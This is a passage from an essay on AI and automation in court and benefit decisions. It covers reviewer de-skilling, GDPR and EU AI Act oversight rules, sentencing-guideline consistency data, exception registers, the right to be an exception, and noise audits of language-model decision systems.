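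Such checking may soon be a large part of some judges' work. CNews reports that under a Russian plan, AI is to prepare 30–50% of draft procedural documents by 2030. Vos (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture to Scottish judges, that AI already informs judges' decisions in China, Brazil and Argentina.

### Losing the ability to check

Even a reviewer with plenty of time needs to be able to recognise a good decision. Sales told the conference in November 2026 that lawyers learn this through work that seems mundane. They read 50 cases and gradually sense which ones matter, or write a note and watch a more experienced colleague criticise it in detail. He said that if judges stop researching, analysing and writing because machines do it for them, their critical faculties "will atrophy".

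Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) reports that the justice saw a contradiction in requiring a human to check an AI-generated judgment while removing the training that enables people to check it. He thought people may lose the ability to recognise wrong answers at all, and that this longer-term danger is greater than any single wrong answer.

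Sales suggested that some lawyers may need to train without AI, and that a smaller group of lawyers and judges may need more intensive training to supervise it. This would be expensive, since firms and courts would be paying people to do work that a machine could do faster. A commenter on Legal Cheek's report called Sales's view outdated and argued that juniors need practice in assessing AI output. They probably do, but someone who has only ever corrected drafts may miss an argument that the draft never considered, even if they are good at finding mistakes on the page.

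Sales predicted that judges might lose skill but did not measure any loss. A court could measure it by having a few judges decide a sample of cases from the original files each year, without AI drafts, and comparing their work with that of judges who normally start from a draft.

Benefit officials who handle only exceptions would lose practice in a different way. They would rarely see an ordinary claim, so they would have less idea of what makes a claim unusual. An official who has read 2,000 late claims knows that hospital stays are common and forged letters are rare. Her successor, who sees only the files that the software flags as suspicious, may come to think that most claimants are lying.

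### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that rest on the person's explicit consent, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. (A separate directive covers police and criminal courts.)

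According to a 2024 speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, the French administrative judge Marc Clément thinks agencies can easily get around rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a machine make the calculations and "advise" an official on what to decide. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* also argues that Article 22 reflects a misconception about how people work with automated systems.

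The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to make a contract. European data protection regulators had already advised that human involvement must be meaningful, with a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result.

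It is still unclear how anyone would prove that a review was meaningful. If officials approve 99% of a system's recommendations, they may be signing without reading, or the system may be right 99% of the time. An agency could find out by giving reviewers some drafts with known errors and counting how many they catch, but Article 22 doesn't require it to.

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for the reviewer. Its high-risk category includes many systems that help judges interpret facts and law, as well as systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Agencies and courts that use the systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training,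 authority and support. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

A system on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. The supplier of a drafting tool might argue that a draft judgment is only preparation, since a judge has to approve it. The evidence that recommendations change what judges do is a good reason to reject that argument.

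None of these duties sets a minimum time per file, and the Act's general duty to provide support doesn't specify how many drafts an official may have to approve in a day. An agency could train its reviewers well, give them full authority to override the system and warn them about automation bias, but still give them 60 files a day and ask for written reasons only when they depart from the recommendation. The law also doesn't specify when a reviewer should be lenient. She may override the system to refuse a claimant it would have paid.

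English judges have mostly discussed consent as the way to allow decisions without this kind of review. Vos (2026), in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, opposed autonomous machine judgments unless the parties give informed consent. Sales noted that the European Convention on Human Rights already lets people waive parts of their right to a fair trial if the waiver is voluntary and informed. Two construction companies can make that choice fairly easily, but a woman who will lose her flat unless her claim succeeds this month may agree to whatever procedure is fastest, especially if the wait for a human official is six months.

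## How can exceptions be allowed without arbitrary differences?

When a reviewer corrects one harsh refusal, the next claimant with the same excuse may still be refused, because they may get a different reviewer or none at all. An agency can try to prevent this by writing exceptions into the rule, adding a general hardship clause, publishing guidelines that officials may depart from if they give reasons, recording each exception so that the next person in the same position gets it too, or sending unusual cases to someone with more freedom to decide.

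### Writing the exceptions into the rule

The legislature could amend the 30-day deadline so that days in hospital don't count. The woman in the invented case spent a week in hospital, so she would have until day 37, and her claim on day 33 would be in time. Claims from other patients like her would also be in time, whether a clerk, a program or a good language model counted the days.

If a deadline has an exception only for people in hospital, someone just as ill at home is still held to it. The legislature can add exceptions for people who are seriously ill, then for people caring for a dying parent, then for people in police custody. Each addition helps a group that somebody has thought of, but also makes the rulebook longer for the officials who use it.

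Software can handle a much longer list. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, describe the extreme case, in which lawmakers would set a goal and a machine would translate it into a separate command, or "microdirective", for every possible situation. On day 27 the woman would get a message on the ward telling her she now had until day 37. Casey and Niblett expect such commands to be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the person as a standard, so lawmakers would no longer have to choose between the two.

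The machine would need an exact goal, though. If the goal were only to prevent improper payments, the best command would be to refuse everyone, and if it were only to prevent hardship, the best command would be to pay everyone. Legislators who disagree about the balance can still pass a statute by using words like "good cause". To replace those words with an exact goal, they would have to agree on how many improper payments to accept to spare one sick person a wrongful refusal.

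The agency would also have to know on day 27 that she was in hospital, so it would need live access to health records. In *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, Penney and Schneier (2023) object to the surveillance such a system would need. They also fear that the law would become too vast and opaque for anyone to know, and ask how courts could then ensure that it applied equally. If the woman got seven extra days and her neighbour got four, neither could easily find out whether a relevant difference explained it, even if the system were perfectly consistent.

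If the list of exceptions is too short, people make exceptions anyway and hide them. In the 1970s, many American states made the death penalty mandatory for certain crimes. According to *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022), many juries refused to convict murderers because a conviction meant an automatic death sentence. A jury that acquits out of pity doesn't explain its decision, so nobody can check whether the next defendant gets the same treatment. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court required courts to consider the offender's character and record before imposing a death sentence.

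### A general hardship clause

A clause that lets the agency depart from any rule "where applying it would cause serious unfairness" covers cases that nobody listed. The hospital patient can use it, and so can the person who was ill at home. The history of the mandatory death penalty suggests that a rigid law needs some such outlet, but not that officials will use it evenly. "Serious unfairness" is a standard, and two officials can disagree about what is serious. Much also depends on whether the officials in charge want to use the clause, as with the one that the Dutch parliament added in 2020.

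Claimants also usually have to ask for an exception. Suppose 50 people miss the deadline because they were in hospital. Only 20 of them know about the clause and ask, and officials grant 16 of those requests. The clause helps most of the people who ask, but 34 of the 50 get nothing, including 30 whose cases no official saw.

A language model could look for hardship in every file, whether or not the claimant asked. That would be an improvement, but a hardship clause would require the model to weigh the deadline against the unfairness of enforcing it. Katz and Zamir's models were bad at this kind of weighing, so a hardship clause in a prompt might have almost no effect, or might cancel the deadline for any claimant with a sympathetic story. The agency could add examples of serious hardship, which would make the clause more predictable but also closer to a list of exceptions.

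### Guidelines with reasoned departures

A guideline sets the normal result and lets officials depart from it if they give reasons. America's federal courts have tried this on a large scale, first in a strict version and then in a loose one.

In 1973 Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, called judges' nearly unchecked sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable" in a society devoted to the rule of law. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 created a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. A judge scores the seriousness of the crime and the offender's criminal record separately, then uses the two scores to look up a sentencing range in a table, such as 33 to 41 months. Until 2005 judges had to sentence within the range unless they found a circumstance that the commission had not adequately considered, and an appeal court could check their reasons.

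The binding guidelines made judges' sentences somewhat more alike. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, reviews the main studies. James Anderson and colleagues estimated that the expected difference in sentence length between two judges fell from 4.9 months in 1986–87 to 3.9 months in 1988–93, or from 17% to 11% of the sentence. If those are percentages of the average sentence, the average rose from about 29 months to about 35. Paul Hofer and colleagues found that the identity of the judge explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. Both figures are small because most of the variation comes from differences between crimes and between offenders' records.

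In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because judges were raising sentences based on facts no jury had found. The Court then made the guidelines advisory. Two decisions in 2007 loosened them further. *Gall* required appeal courts to defer more to judges who sentenced outside the range, and *Kimbrough* allowed judges to do so because they disagreed with the commission's policy.

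Yang measured the effect with records of more than 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009, using courts that assign cases to judges at random. Before *Booker*, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average got 2.6 more months in prison. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, the difference was 5.3 months. Ryan Scott's earlier study of ten judges in Boston shows how such a gap can arise. Some judges still sentenced below the range about 16% of the time, as they had before *Booker*, while others did so in as many as 53% of cases.

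Judges still had to explain their sentences after *Booker*, so a duty to give reasons was not enough to keep sentencing consistent between judges. The decision removed a binding default and strict review by appeal courts. Yang's comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, but it suggests that an agency that asks for reasons and never checks them will get little consistency.

The gap between judges continued to grow. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compares judges in 30 cities by how far, on average, their sentences were above or below the guideline minimum. If the most lenient judge in a city averages 30% below and the harshest 10% below, the spread is 20 points. The Commission found that the average spread rose from 18.2 points just after *Booker* to 23.7 after *Gall* and 27.6 in the years from 2011. The standard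 deviation, which takes every judge into account rather than only the two most extreme in each city, also rose, from 5.8 to 8.3.

In some cities the spread between judges narrowed. In Oklahoma City it fell from 32.1 points to 6.9, Law360 reports, though with only six or seven judges there, a single retirement could have caused much of the drop. The average sentence there also moved further below the guideline minimum, so the judges became more alike while following the guideline less.

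A literature review by the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes a study that found no increase in aggregate disparity after *Booker*, and a small reduction immediately after the decision. This could be compatible with Yang's results. If the judge's identity explains only 1–2% of the variation in sentences, total variation can fall even as differences between judges grow. Yang's measure is the relevant one for a defendant who wants to know whether another judge would have sent him to prison for longer.

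Because these comparisons of judges use each judge's average, they measure level noise but don't show how the guidelines affected pattern noise, which was about as large in the 1981 survey of federal judges.

Binding judges can also give prosecutors more power. Yang (2014) finds that prosecutors probably contribute a good deal to the disparities. They appear to decide whether to bring a charge that carries a mandatory minimum sentence partly according to which judge has the case. A prosecutor who does this can cancel out a judge's leniency, and guidelines for judges do not prevent it.

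In November 2025, most of the listed grounds for departure were removed from the guidelines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that judges had increasingly relied on general factors in the sentencing statute instead. Judges now calculate the range and then consider those factors. In a letter accompanying the new manual, the commission's chair stressed that courts may still consider the deleted grounds, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) has kept them in an appendix. Judges therefore keep their freedom, but they have lost a shared list of reasons that made one judge's exceptions easier to compare with another's.

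A benefit office could copy the stricter version with a guideline to refuse claims after 30 days. An official could still accept the hospital patient's late claim if she wrote down her reasons and a senior colleague could overturn her decision. The American figures are the best evidence for any of these methods, and they show a modest improvement.

### Making an exception count for the next person

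Suppose the official who accepts the claim must also record her reason in a register, in general terms and without names, for example "in hospital when the deadline passed". The official who handles the next late claim searches the register. If the reason fits, he has to accept the claim, point to a relevant difference, or ask a senior colleague to overrule the earlier decision openly. Courts that follow precedent work roughly this way.

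The first official has to decide how general her reason is. "In hospital when the deadline passed" excludes someone who was ill at home. "Too ill to file" includes him, and "late through no fault of her own" also includes people whose letters never arrived. The agency could ask her to decide two or three such cases when she makes the entry, while she still remembers why she accepted the claim.

A register also raises the cost of making an exception. If accepting a claim costs €2,000 and 300 people a year have the same excuse, the first exception commits the agency to €600,000 a year. An official who knows this may refuse a claimant she would otherwise have helped. That is unfortunate for him, but the agency can't fairly make an exception for him that it can't afford to make for everyone with the same excuse.

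People the agency refused last year for the same lateness have a complaint too, and most of them will never hear about the new entry. Software could find them by searching old refusals. This would be expensive, so an agency might reasonably limit the search to the past year or two.

Decision-makers might not follow the register. Precedents had little effect on the federal judges in the war crimes appeal or on Katz and Zamir's language models, so an agency that uses a model should not rely on pasting the register into the prompt. Once a reason has come up several times and senior officials have confirmed it, they could turn it into a listed exception, which software applies more reliably.

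### Sending unusual cases to a person

In the most popular design, software decides ordinary claims and passes unusual ones to an official. The hospital patient gets her exception if the software flags her file as unusual and the official is willing to help. Neither is certain, as the evidence on human overrides shows.

Cen and Raghavan explain why the first step is so hard. If an agency could identify everyone its rule doesn't fit, it could correct the rule and would have no exceptions left to find. Some people are exceptions because cases like theirs were rare in the data, or because the data came from another time or place. Others are exceptions because the model is too simple, or because the fact that distinguishes them isn't in the file. If the form has no room for a claimant's hospital letter, for example, her file will look ordinary and a filter for unusual files will miss her.

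They therefore propose a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. An agency could not presume that a rule suits a claimant just because it is accurate on average. Before a decision that would harm her, it would have to take as much care to rule out that she is an exception as the possible harm deserves. They ask agencies to consider three things:

- *Individualisation* is how much relevant information about this person the rule uses.
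- *Uncertainty* is how sure anyone can be of the answer, even with that information.
- *Harm* is what the person would lose if the rule didn't fit her.

Tailoring a decision more closely to a person's circumstances doesn't always make it less uncertain. Suppose an agency has 4,000 past late claims to learn from. Of these, 200 involved a hospital stay, 12 involved a hospital stay and an eviction, and only one of those 12 claimants also lived alone. A rule that uses all three facts fits the woman more closely, but it is based on only one earlier case.

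Cen and Raghavan also separate uncertainty that more information could remove from uncertainty that it could not. Whether a defendant will return to court is partly unknowable on the day of the bail hearing. Late claims are usually different, because they depend on past events. A telephone call to the ward would show whether the woman was there, so uncertainty is a poor reason for an agency to refuse her.

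The possible harm can be turned into a threshold. Suppose that wrongly refusing someone with a good cause is ten times as bad as wrongly paying someone without one, and let p be the chance that this claimant has a good cause. Refusing her is the better bet only if

10 × p < 1 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be below 1/11, or about 9%. A system that refused everyone whose chance was under 50% would ignore the difference in harm. With this threshold, the agency would refer or accept a claimant with a 20% chance, even though she probably has no good cause. It would also catch some people whose files look ordinary, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that they are unusual.

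The right would not entitle anyone to win, and a careful decision could respect it yet turn out wrong. Tossing a coin would violate the right even of people who got the correct answer, because nobody should decide a serious matter that way. To challenge a decision, a claimant would first show that the agency had neglected one of the three factors. The agency could reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or harmed other people disproportionately, and the claimant could then propose a workable alternative.

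Cen and Raghavan contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a risk score whose method was secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge, partly because he could have denied or explained the information that went into the score. Cen and Raghavan object that this put an enormous burden on him, and that the score's general accuracy didn't show that it was suitable for him.

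Their proposal is a legal argument, and they leave open how to measure harm. One of their premises is also out of date. They wrote in 2022 that most data-driven rules have fixed inputs and can't take in a new kind of fact, but a language model can read a letter that nobody planned for. Uncertainty is still a problem for language models. Equal treatment is also still a problem, because the right guarantees each person careful consideration, and two careful officials may disagree. Referral needs something like the register so that people with similar cases get the same answer whichever day they are referred.

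### How to audit a language model for noise

A *noise audit* gives the same files to several decision-makers and measures how much their answers differ. Auditing people this way is slow and expensive, but an agency can run a language model on the same file as often as it likes and change one fact at a time. The agency should do this before the model decides any real claims.

The first step is to choose a few hundred old files, including many borderline ones, since almost any model will be steady on easy cases. The agency then writes down which facts should count and how much variation it will tolerate. It has to do this before it sees the results, because a manager who has already bought the system will be tempted to find whatever it does acceptable. An audit of late claims might look like this, with thresholds invented for illustration:

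| Change between the two files | Right response | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model runs again) | Same decision | At most 2% change |
| Prompt reworded with the same meaning | Same decision | At most 3% change |
| Charming cover note added | Same decision | No more changes than with identical files |
| Claimant's plea repeated three times | Same decision | No more changes than with identical files |
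| Hospital letter removed | Acceptance becomes refusal | At least 95% change |
| Hospital stay ended on day 12 | Acceptance becomes refusal | At least 90% change |
| Serious illness at home instead of in hospital | Still accepts | At most 5% change |

The agency should then repeat the whole audit with other models. If two models pass every test but give different decisions for people who were ill at home, the statute or the prompt probably doesn't settle how to treat them, and the agency should decide.

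The identical files provide the baseline for every other comparison. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested LLM graders, which are models that assess other models' answers, by adding trivial noise to the text, such as informal fillers and punctuation changes. At a realistic level of noise, a Llama model changed its verdict about 12% of the time, even though it always picked its most likely token, while a GPT model did so only about 2% of the time. If an auditor changed a claimant's name and saw 12% of the Llama model's verdicts change, she might report discrimination when trivial noise would have had the same effect.

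The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose 300 pairs of identical files produce 12 changed decisions, and 300 pairs that differ only in the cover note produce 18. The difference between those totals could be chance. But if 16 of the 18 changes favour the claimant with the charming note, something is wrong, since random variation would favour that claimant so often in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

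A small audit can easily miss arbitrary differences. If an irrelevant detail changes 1% of decisions, an audit of 50 pairs will find no changes 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while an audit of 300 pairs will find none only 5% of the time. In an agency that handles 20,000 late claims a year, that detail would change 200 decisions.

It is hard to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how sensitive LLM graders are to wording, warns that if two versions mean different things, a model that answers both correctly will look unstable. It checks that no version reverses the question, but it can't ensure that every model treats "accurate" and "factually correct" as equivalent. In a benefit office, "good cause" and "good excuse" might set different standards, so a lawyer should approve each version before the audit.

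Changes that should affect a decision need as much testing as changes that shouldn't. *BabelJudge* (2026), another test for graders, spoils an answer by cutting off the end, altering numbers or removing names, and checks whether the grader detects the damage. It also lengthens answers by repeating sentences, because a grader that rates the padded version higher is rewarding length. A system that always gave the same decision would pass every consistency test in the table, but it would fail when the hospital letter was removed, because the decision should then change.

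An audit covers only the facts that somebody thought to change. When a claimant wins an appeal, the agency can add her file to the audit set, paired with a copy that omits the fact that won the appeal. The agency also has to repeat the audit whenever the model or the prompt changes.

### Helping people agree

Officials will still decide many cases, and researchers have also looked for ways to make their decisions more consistent. Some American federal courts used to hold sentencing councils, in which a judge discussed a case with colleagues before choosing the sentence. Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel (1975) found that the councils reduced disagreement only modestly.

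*(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) compared several aids in an experiment with 643 people recruited online. Each participant estimated the prices of the same 30 flats in New York and then reviewed the estimates. Some reviewed them one at a time, with or without a computer's prediction of the price. Others saw two flats at a time, either in random pairs or in pairs that an algorithm chose because the participant had ranked the two flats in the opposite order from most people.

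Neither looking again without help nor seeing random pairs brought people's estimates closer together. The computer's predictions moved estimates about $122,000 closer to the group's average and $105,000 closer to the real price. The chosen pairs moved them about $26,000 closer to the average and $33,000 closer to the real price. The chosen pairs had a smaller effect partly because participants saw only some of the flats again. They revised about 70% of the estimates they saw in chosen pairs, much the same as with the predictions.

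The chosen pairs are more interesting for legal decisions because the method works without a right answer. The researchers only had to ask other people which of two flats was more expensive. Telling participants that most people disagreed with them made no significant difference, so showing them the pair was enough. A benefit office could similarly show a clerk that she had refused an intensive-care patient and accepted a holidaymaker, without telling her which decision to change.

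In this experiment, though, the question of which flat cost more had a correct answer, and the majority usually got it right. In an office where most clerks never read handwritten notes, the algorithm would prompt the one clerk who does to reconsider her decisions. The participants were also amateurs who had just taken a tutorial showing them how inaccurate their guesses were. A judge with 20 years' experience may be less willing to reconsider.

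Since then, researchers have looked for a similarly simple way to make language models agree with one another. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) analyses 50 prompts for LLM graders and finds that none of the features it examined, such as length, sentence structure or the role assigned to the model, was consistently associated with greater agreement between models. An agency therefore can't rely on a well-written prompt to make different models agree, and will have to test the prompt it plans to use.

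### Is an exception with a rule still mercy?

Suppose an agency decides to accept late claims from anyone who is seriously ill and about to lose their home. A woman who meets both conditions and put off the form while she was in hospital now has a right to her money. The official who pays her isn't being merciful, because he isn't allowed to refuse. Someone who thinks mercy is a gift that nobody can claim as a right will say that the agency has abolished it.

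The objection doesn't affect the hospital patient who had a good excuse, because she asked for equity and not mercy.

The objection is right about the official in the case of the woman without an excuse. But the people who wrote the exception may still have been merciful, and this is also true when software carries out their instructions.

The first official to spare someone in this position is free to refuse, so she shows mercy. By recording her reason in a register, she also gives the next person a claim, and the second official has to follow her. Tasioulas also thinks that mercy can be a duty, but a register goes further because it lets the next claimant insist on the same treatment.

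A defender of spontaneous mercy could reply that the official responded to this particular woman in a way that no general description captures. To test this, a colleague could ask the official whether she would also spare a man with the same illness and eviction date who also had no excuse. If so, she has a general reason, even if she finds it hard to put into words. If not, she has to name a difference between him and the woman, or he has a fair complaint.

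The objection does succeed against an exhaustive list. Eventually someone will miss the deadline for a reason nobody imagined, and if no official has the power to act on it, she will get neither equity nor mercy. An agency that wants to allow mercy has to let someone make a first exception. If it also requires officials to repeat that exception in similar cases, some will be more reluctant to make it, and a few claimants will lose help an official might have given them quietly.
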